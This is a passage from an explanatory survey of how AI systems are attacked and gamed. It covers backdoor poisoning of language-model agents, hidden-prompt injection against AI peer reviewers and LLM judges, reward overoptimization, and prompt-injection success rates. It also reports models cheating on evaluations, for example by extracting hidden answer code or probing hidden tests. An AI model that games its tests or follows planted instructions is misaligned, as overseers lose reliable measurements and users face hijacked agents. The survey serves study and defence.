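Those figures come from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that showed the link in example conversations were much less effective, reaching 3.2% for the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but may not correct a stated fact.

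The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could do this. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. This was a single run with the weaker trigger, the rare characters, so it is weak evidence of how many documents the file-path trigger would need.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that they were, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, though from few runs. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for an attack without a trigger, which planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over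 Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the share of test cases favouring the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, that model was only 2.6 percentage points above an unpoisoned one, whereas the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Perhaps later training weakens a preference that is always active more than a rule that stays dormant until triggered, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

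### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test set measures behaviour only on the inputs it contains, which almost never include the trigger. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a separate test of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the harmful command.

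Guessing the trigger is impractical if it can be any phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Close guesses don't help much either. One of the poisoned Llama models still refused 93% of the time when given phrases that resembled the trigger.

Researchers have developed other ways to look for backdoors. A program can flag unusual strings in a model's input, search for phrases that abruptly change the model's behaviour, or compare its internal activity with that of clean models. Developers can also train the model on more clean data to try to erase any backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that flagging unusual strings causes false alarms, because real text contains many of them, and that retraining may not work on large models. Flagging would also miss a trigger that looks normal, such as an ordinary file path.

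Filtering the training data makes poisoning harder but doesn't remove the threat. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000. That would stop somebody writing them by hand, but perhaps not somebody with a program that posts comments. Anthropic points out that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method, but the defender still has to know what to look for. For agents, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check commands before they run, because the harmful command has to appear then, whatever the trigger was.

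### Artists' tools and propaganda sites

Some people poison data openly, for a cause. *Nightshade* (2023) presents a tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It changes an image slightly, so that a picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people but like a cat to a model. A generator that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The researchers report that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. So few are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few images of any one subject.

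Such tools are meant to push developers to license the images they use. The experiments show that the method can work when a model trains on the altered images, but not that it has harmed a commercial generator or changed a company's policy. Artists also have to publish the altered images first, which gives developers a chance to look for ways to detect or clean them.

Propagandists may be trying something similar with text. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, so researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspect that the sites are meant for chatbots. They call this "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt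 AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Two 2025 audits reached very different results. In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. It also found that 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly with a warning or as one side of a dispute. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to dispute it.

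Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The paper concludes that the cause is a lack of good sources, not manipulation. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone trying to influence chatbots would have good reason to write about what reputable outlets haven't covered.

Neither audit shows that the articles changed a model through its training. The chatbots in the second audit could search the web, so one that cited a Pravda page may have found it while answering. To tell whether training had an effect, researchers would have to turn search off, or train one model with the network's articles and another without them. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data as a precaution, but the articles could still turn up in a web search.

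## Gaming a system that scores or ranks

People who apply for a loan or a university place can often change what the system that scores their application measures about them, though they usually can't tamper with its training data.

A scoring system can rarely measure directly what its owner wants to know, such as whether an applicant will do well at university. Instead, it uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that predicted success in past data. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If an admissions office trained a system that counts books, parents who learned of this could raise the count by buying books that nobody reads, without making their child any better prepared.

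### Goodhart's law

The books are an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote a common wording of the law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law concerns a correlation observed before anything depended on it. Book counts predicted success when parents bought books to read. Once a university place depends on the count, some parents will raise it without reading more, and it will predict success less well. The law doesn't specify how much accuracy a measure loses or how fast, and it can apply even when nobody breaks a rule. Hardt and colleagues write that it suggests a classifier open to public scrutiny becomes useless, but their paper shows that such a classifier can stay useful if its owner plans for the gaming.

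Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that lists four ways a measure can fail as a target. If the measure is noisy, the highest scorers owe part of their score to luck. The correlation between the measure and quality may not hold at extreme values that were rare in the original data. People may change the measure without affecting the quality, as the parents do with books, or an opponent may deliberately exploit the measure.

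### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues model the contest as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (-1) each input. The Contestant, who knows f, may then change the input x into another input Δ(x) at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). The payoffs are

Jury: probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: average of f(Δ(x)) - c(x, Δ(x))

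where h(x) is the correct answer for the original input. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury can predict this, and should choose the classifier that will be most accurate after the Contestant has responded.

Suppose a lender knows that applicants with a score of 600 or more repay their loans and that the others don't. A loan is worth $150 to an applicant, who can raise their score with a trick that costs $3 a point and has no effect on repayment. An applicant will therefore buy up to 50 points. If the lender sets the bar at 600, anyone who scores between 550 and 600 will buy enough points to reach it, so the lender raises the bar to 650.

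| Score before buying | Bar at 600 | Bar at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | Refused | Refused |
| 570 | Buys 30 points for $90, gets the loan | Refused |
| 620 | Gets the loan at no cost | Buys 30 points for $90, gets the loan |
| 660 | Gets the loan at no cost | Gets the loan at no cost |

The higher bar makes the lender's decisions accurate again, except for those about applicants with exactly 600, who would only break even. If honest applicants' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 650, they pay $75 on average for this accuracy, half of what the loan is worth to them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same effect with a bar that moves from 50 to 52.

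Moving the cutoff works this well only because every applicant pays the same price per point. If prices differed, an applicant with a score of 560 who could buy points for $1.50 each would reach 650 for $135 and get a loan. An applicant with a score of 610 who had to pay $6 per point would need $240 and would give up, although the lender would have liked to lend to her.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when the costs of gaming are "separable". Roughly, this means that every state has a value, like the price of a book collection, and the cost of changing states is the difference between the new value and the old one. For general costs, they proved that even closely approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier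 even when there was only a little gaming and the assumptions about spammers' costs were inaccurate.

### Gaming and real improvement

In this game, the Contestant's change never affects the correct answer, because h depends only on the original input. In reality, someone who responds to a score may become a better applicant.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) discuss a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If past applicants with more contributions were better programmers, the reason could be that skilled people contribute more or that contributing builds skill. Either would produce the same correlation, but an applicant who contributes more to impress the company becomes a better programmer only if contributing builds skill.

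Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f encourages as

I(f) = average of Y after people respond to f - average of Y before

where Y is the quality that the decision-maker cares about. If I(f) is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. This makes the distinction causal, since it depends on what would happen to Y if people changed their behaviour. A correlation in past data can't settle that.

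A score need not use only features that cause the quality it measures. A test score doesn't cause knowledge, but a test can still encourage students to learn if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. If buying the answers is easier, the same test encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding out which variables cause which. So a company that has only the records of past applicants generally can't be sure what its score will encourage.

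### Language models as judges

Human ratings of a new language model can take weeks to collect, so developers often have another language model grade its answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three such benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge, using a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from a reference model, the null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best model scored 8.96.

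Constant texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's form, so the judge treated forged entries as the answers it was supposed to compare. This is a kind of prompt injection. AlpacaEval's designers had added the length adjustment to keep long answers from giving models an advantage. The successful text was short, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

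That judge is now an old model, and anyone who read the answers would have noticed the trick. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used a newer method that leaves nothing odd in the text. They had a language model reword the abstracts of scientific papers, leaving the rest unchanged, and kept the versions that an AI reviewer rated highest. They estimate that this costs about $1 and takes about five minutes per paper.

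Researchers had GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash review 80 papers that conferences had rejected. They tried three rewording strategies on each paper, and the best of the three raised the rating by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of papers. The average gain in these cases was 0.88 points on a ten-point scale with GPT and 1.31 with Gemini. Chance can't explain this success rate, because three attempts at a 5% significance threshold would produce false successes for at most 15% of papers.

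The reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, even though the papers' experiments hadn't changed. A clearer abstract might deserve a slightly better rating, but mainly for presentation. The evidence is weaker for journals. On 20 papers from Nature Communications, the strongest strategy succeeded 20% of the time with Gemini and 5% with GPT, and the 5% could be due to chance.

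### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A cruder method is to hide instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript, in white or tiny text. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, contained such instructions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 of these manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin calls the count a lower bound, because authors could delete the text before posting a paper publicly.

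It is hard to tell how well these instructions worked. In an experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own trial, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, since a trap would work just as well without asking for praise.

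In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, called hidden instructions misconduct even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use AI. It compared hiding them to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept one. According to Li and colleagues, two other large conferences, CVPR and ICLR, now treat hidden instructions as collusion.

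In 2026, ICML's organisers used the technique themselves. They hid text in every submitted paper to identify reviews written by language models, according to *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, an article in The Transmitter. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) says that this caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use such models. People checked every flagged review by hand, and the conference then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the 506. NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid text in papers. Sara Atito, a researcher who noticed it while reviewing, told The Transmitter that this was a "poor mechanism" that wouldn't solve the bigger problems with peer review.

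### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

A language model can learn to game a score without anyone intending it. Developers want the model to give answers that people prefer, but asking people to rate every answer during training would cost too much. Instead, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This favours any answer that scores well, whether or not people would like it.

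Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its quality falls. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model continued to rise.

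The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured the distance d from the original policy as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n,

d² = ln n - (n - 1)/n

and the gain in true quality followed the curve

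R(d) = d × (α - βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 6 answers is 0.79 better than an average one, the best of about 1,400 is 1.25 better, and the best of 60,000 is only 1.16 better. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself in many steps, the curve was R(d) = d × (α - β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

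Ordinary noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and they vary equally. On average, true quality would then rise by half a point for every extra point of score. It would never fall, so the reward model must also make errors of another kind.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train the policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline. However, GPT-4 rated the answers' quality, and models like it have biases.

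More comparisons allow a developer to push further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality between answers, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data determine the limit, and moving the policy further can't raise it. With p = 0.5, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

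In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak quality grew about as slowly as this formula predicts. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. A model with 70 billion parameters again judged quality in place of people, so the quality that people perceive could peak earlier or later.

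### Secrecy, costlier features, audits and retraining

Keeping a classifier secret takes little effort, but information about it can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Some attacks hardly need that information. The reworded abstracts, for example, also raised ratings from AI reviewers that the search hadn't used, though less often. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who must estimate a hidden rule from the data available to them. Honest applicants can guess wrong too. In the loan example, someone with a score of 620 who thinks the bar is still 600 buys nothing and is refused because the bar is now 650.

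Making the features harder to fake helps more predictably. If a point cost $15, applicants would buy at most 10, so a bar of 610 would be enough. Only honest applicants between 600 and 610 would have to pay. Ideally, faking a feature would defeat the purpose of gaming the system. A spammer who wants people to click on a link to malware gains nothing by removing the link to get past a filter.

Random audits could remove the need to raise the bar for honest applicants. Suppose the lender investigates 10% of applicants, and anyone who has bought points loses the loan and pays a $500 fine. The expected benefit of cheating falls from $150 to 0.9 × $150 - 0.1 × $500 = $85, enough to pay for 28 points instead of 50. A fine of $1,350 would reduce it to zero, and the bar could stay at 600. But the audit has to detect what the score missed, and an applicant accused by mistake would lose the loan and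 pay the fine. For papers, Lin suggests comparing the text that a program extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. That would expose many hidden instructions, but it can't detect a reworded abstract.

Retraining on recent data in small steps can leave a lender's bar only halfway to where it should be. The lender would find that people who now score exactly 600 don't repay, and would raise the bar slightly. Applicants would buy a few more points, and the lender would raise the bar again. If scores are evenly spread and both kinds of mistake cost the same, this stops at about 625, where half of those who bought points to reach the bar repay. The lender would still be making bad loans to applicants who scored between 575 and 600 before buying points. Going straight to 650 avoids those loans, but the lender has to know what points cost. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*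 (2017) studies a learner who doesn't know people's costs and proposes a new classifier in each round.

Retraining is more useful if the lender also checks whether people's changes were real. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter and finds out from how people respond. Suppose the lender starts to reward regular saving. If applicants who save more in response also repay more often, saving probably improves repayment. If they don't, the lender can drop saving from the score. To learn this, the lender has to make some loans before knowing whether the new score works, then wait to see who repays.

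## Average scores and worst-case performance

The Hotmail spam filters, the image classifiers and the hijacked email assistants mostly did well on ordinary tests, in which nobody chose inputs to make them fail. When somebody does, the error rate can be much higher.

### Two kinds of error

Let D stand for the source of a system's ordinary inputs x, each with a correct answer y. The average error of a system f is

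E_avg = probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a random (x, y) from D

Clean accuracy is an estimate of 1 - E_avg. If an opponent may pick any input from a set A, the error that matters is

E_worst = max over (x, y) in A of [1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0]

The worst-case error over a set of inputs A equals 1 if the system gets even one input in A wrong. The robust accuracy of an image classifier combines average and worst-case performance, because the photographs are drawn at random and an opponent can only make a small change to each one.

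Suppose a system handles a million different requests, all equally common, and gets one of them wrong. Its average error is 0.0001%, but an opponent who knows the bad request can make the system fail every time by sending that request. Even an average error of zero doesn't rule out such failures if the opponent can send inputs that never occur in ordinary use.

An average score does limit the errors on new inputs if these resemble the old ones. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in the new setting as in D, and the right answers are the same, then

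E_new ≤ k × E_avg

If a diagnostic program has an average error rate of 2% on its test data, its error rate will be at most 6% in a hospital where no kind of patient is more than three times as common as in that data. But an attacker can repeatedly send an input that normally appears once in a billion. That input is then a billion times as common as usual, so the same calculation gives a limit far above 100%, which is useless.

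### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^n

The table applies this to the lowest and highest success rates in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 26 attempts | 200 attempts |
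|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Even against the most robust model, an attacker would need only about 460 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Sending them takes little effort if the attacker uses a program.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and participants in the competition succeeded less often than the formula predicts. If they spread their attempts evenly, they made roughly 500 per model and scenario. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, they should have beaten the most robust model in about 34 of the 37 scenarios that counted, but they beat it in 13. Anthropic's coding figures for the same model are also lower than the formula predicts. A 0.7% success rate for one attempt would give 75% after 200 independent attempts, but the reported rate was 17.5%.

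The likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts per scenario the attacker succeeds in only 43% of them, because more attempts don't help where the attack can't work.

Learning has the opposite effect. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the agent's response to an attack and improve the attack before submitting it for judging. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Skill varied a lot, and an expert's fiftieth attempt is more likely to succeed than a beginner's first. Over the whole competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so people weren't running out of attacks that worked.

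If each attempt succeeds with probability p, n attempts will produce p × n successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. An attack with a 0.5% success rate that reaches a million email assistants would hijack 5,000 of them on average. The success rate of a real mass mailing would probably be lower, because the competitors knew more than its sender would.

### Shortcuts

A system can do much worse than its test score even when nobody is attacking it. One cause is relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

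In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions and not the shapes themselves. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. A test set from the same source can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

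Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

Newer models also take shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, with and without the images. Some of these questions can be answered from the text alone, so clinicians picked out 175 that they agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the image fell to 20%, so its extra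 correct answers had evidently depended on which options appeared together. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, which is arguably what a doctor should want, and therefore got only 3.4% right.

In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped each image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of this drop may have come from the new images being harder to read. The test also had only 40 questions.

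Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for the cues themselves. Across six sets of medical questions, open models averaged 62.6% with everything available, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

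Wang and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Without the image, accuracy on these questions was 5.2%, well below chance, presumably because they were chosen partly for how much each one depended on the image. The low score doesn't mean that the models use the images properly, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the remaining questions are free of shortcuts.

### New places and new patients

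Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. It often exposes shortcuts, but it can also harm a system that has learned sensible rules. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a model that classifies tumours in images of tissue did worse on images from two other sites. Scanners and staining methods can change how such images look. A program can measure the change without using any diagnoses, which gives an early warning, but the measurement doesn't show whether the change affects accuracy.

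*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examines how much of the loss in performance comes from differences between patients. The researchers developed a model on data from four hospitals, tested it on a fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been the test hospital. At four of them, the model did worse than it had on the development data. When the researchers counted only patients who resembled those in the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four. For such patients, a hospital could rely on the original test result. At the hospital where the gap didn't shrink, the mix of patients evidently wasn't the main problem.

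A hospital can use such a comparison to decide which patients a doctor should assess separately. The comparison offers much less protection against an attacker, who can make a malicious input look typical.

### Flawed and leaked test questions

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can also give a wrong estimate of average performance. Scores are too high if models saw the answers during training, and too low if the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong.

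SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, has both faults. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a problem description and the project's code, and its solution has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

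They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that wasn't in the description, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages refer to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, so they don't describe the whole benchmark. They amount to about 82 faulty problems among the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the remaining problems and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

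Models could still score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning included the software version that introduced the required setting.

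The audit doesn't show how many points any model gained this way. OpenAI was also judging a test on which it competed with other companies. However, *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from the independent research group Epoch AI, likewise rates the benchmark "Flawed".

### Models that exploit the scoring

The model itself can also exploit the test while it is running to get a high score, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

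In June 2026, cheating made one prominent result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

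| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it concluded from other evidence that the model was not far more capable than its competitors.

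Gaming does not always make a test's results useless. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on long engineering tasks and found that they tried to exploit the test in 38 of 2,912 attempts, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grading program used its own clean copy of the code. Eight exploits of other kinds did earn points. The researchers set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

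The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the instructions probably did too. METR says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Training may also matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with such tests, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model that had extra reinforcement learning, though this is only one comparison within one model family. The survey recommends that researchers report how they decided what counted as an exploit, how many runs they made, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

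### Weaknesses that newer systems have lost

Some well-known weaknesses have turned out to be temporary. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so many researchers expected them to do badly on temperatures beyond those in the records. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), a global study published earlier that year found evidence that they did, and treated this as a structural limit of the models.

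*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for newer AI models that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. These models predicted record-breaking heat better than the leading European physics-based system in every region and at every forecast length in the study. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result.

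Part of the earlier weakness came from how researchers had scored the forecasts. Many studies compared single forecasts from models designed for different goals. A model designed to minimize average error tends to forecast a temperature near the middle of the plausible range, which is seldom a record. Wessel and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires probability forecasts. Their study covers heat, so results may differ for other extremes.

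In the medical tests, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's accuracy only when the image was missing. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones even on the stricter tests, though only modestly. All six models they tested are now at least a year old.

### Why a fixed list of attacks makes a defence look strong

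Many developers test a defence on a published list of attacks. Write s(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defence d, and L for the list. The test measures

average over a in L of s(a, d)

An attacker who knows the defence looks for

max over all possible a of s(a, d)

The second number can't be lower than the first, since the attacker can use anything on the list. It is often much higher, because the listed attacks worked on earlier systems and were not adapted to the new defence, whose developer could read the list. A filter that only blocks 500 listed attacks by their exact wording would get a perfect score on them, but an attacker might get past it by changing a few words.

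Average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

A model's accuracy can drop on new examples even when no attacker is adapting to it. Guard models are classifiers that check requests to a chatbot and block harmful ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he had written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

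The two sets weren't equally difficult. At least 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a guard model can get harmless prompts right by blocking very little. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because even if Qwen3Guard got every harmless public prompt right, it must have caught more than 80% of the harmful ones.

Young suggests that the guard models had trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented a harmful request as research or business. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, so a large drop was not inevitable. Scores on public prompts alone would not have revealed this difference between the two models.

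### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Attacks aside, a user may want to know whether an agent that booked a flight correctly today will do so tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure this. They define 12 metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
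- Robustness is how much accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety depends on how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The formula for consistent outcomes shows how this differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

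(2p - 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both be 80% accurate but differ in consistency. One solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and never solves the others, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do. The second has only a 33% chance of getting a given task right five times in a row, assuming the runs are independent.

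Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one with 165 research and file-handling tasks and one that simulated an airline's customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded each request in five ways, and made tools fail with 20% probability.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over this period. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, and they broke fewer rules. Most models also handled tool failures well. But they still got different results on repeated runs, and many did worse when a request was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

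Errors in the benchmark caused some of the apparent unreliability, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26. The agents' confidence matched their results better on those tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a customer database the other 1% would still get a good score. They also left out deliberate attacks, so a high score does not show that an agent can resist prompt injection. They tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and used a language model to judge rule violations.

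*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two questions for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can keep control of them. It also recommends checking everything an agent does during a task. An assistant that deletes a file and then restores it may end with the right result, but it might not be able to restore the next file it deletes.

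### What a good robustness test contains

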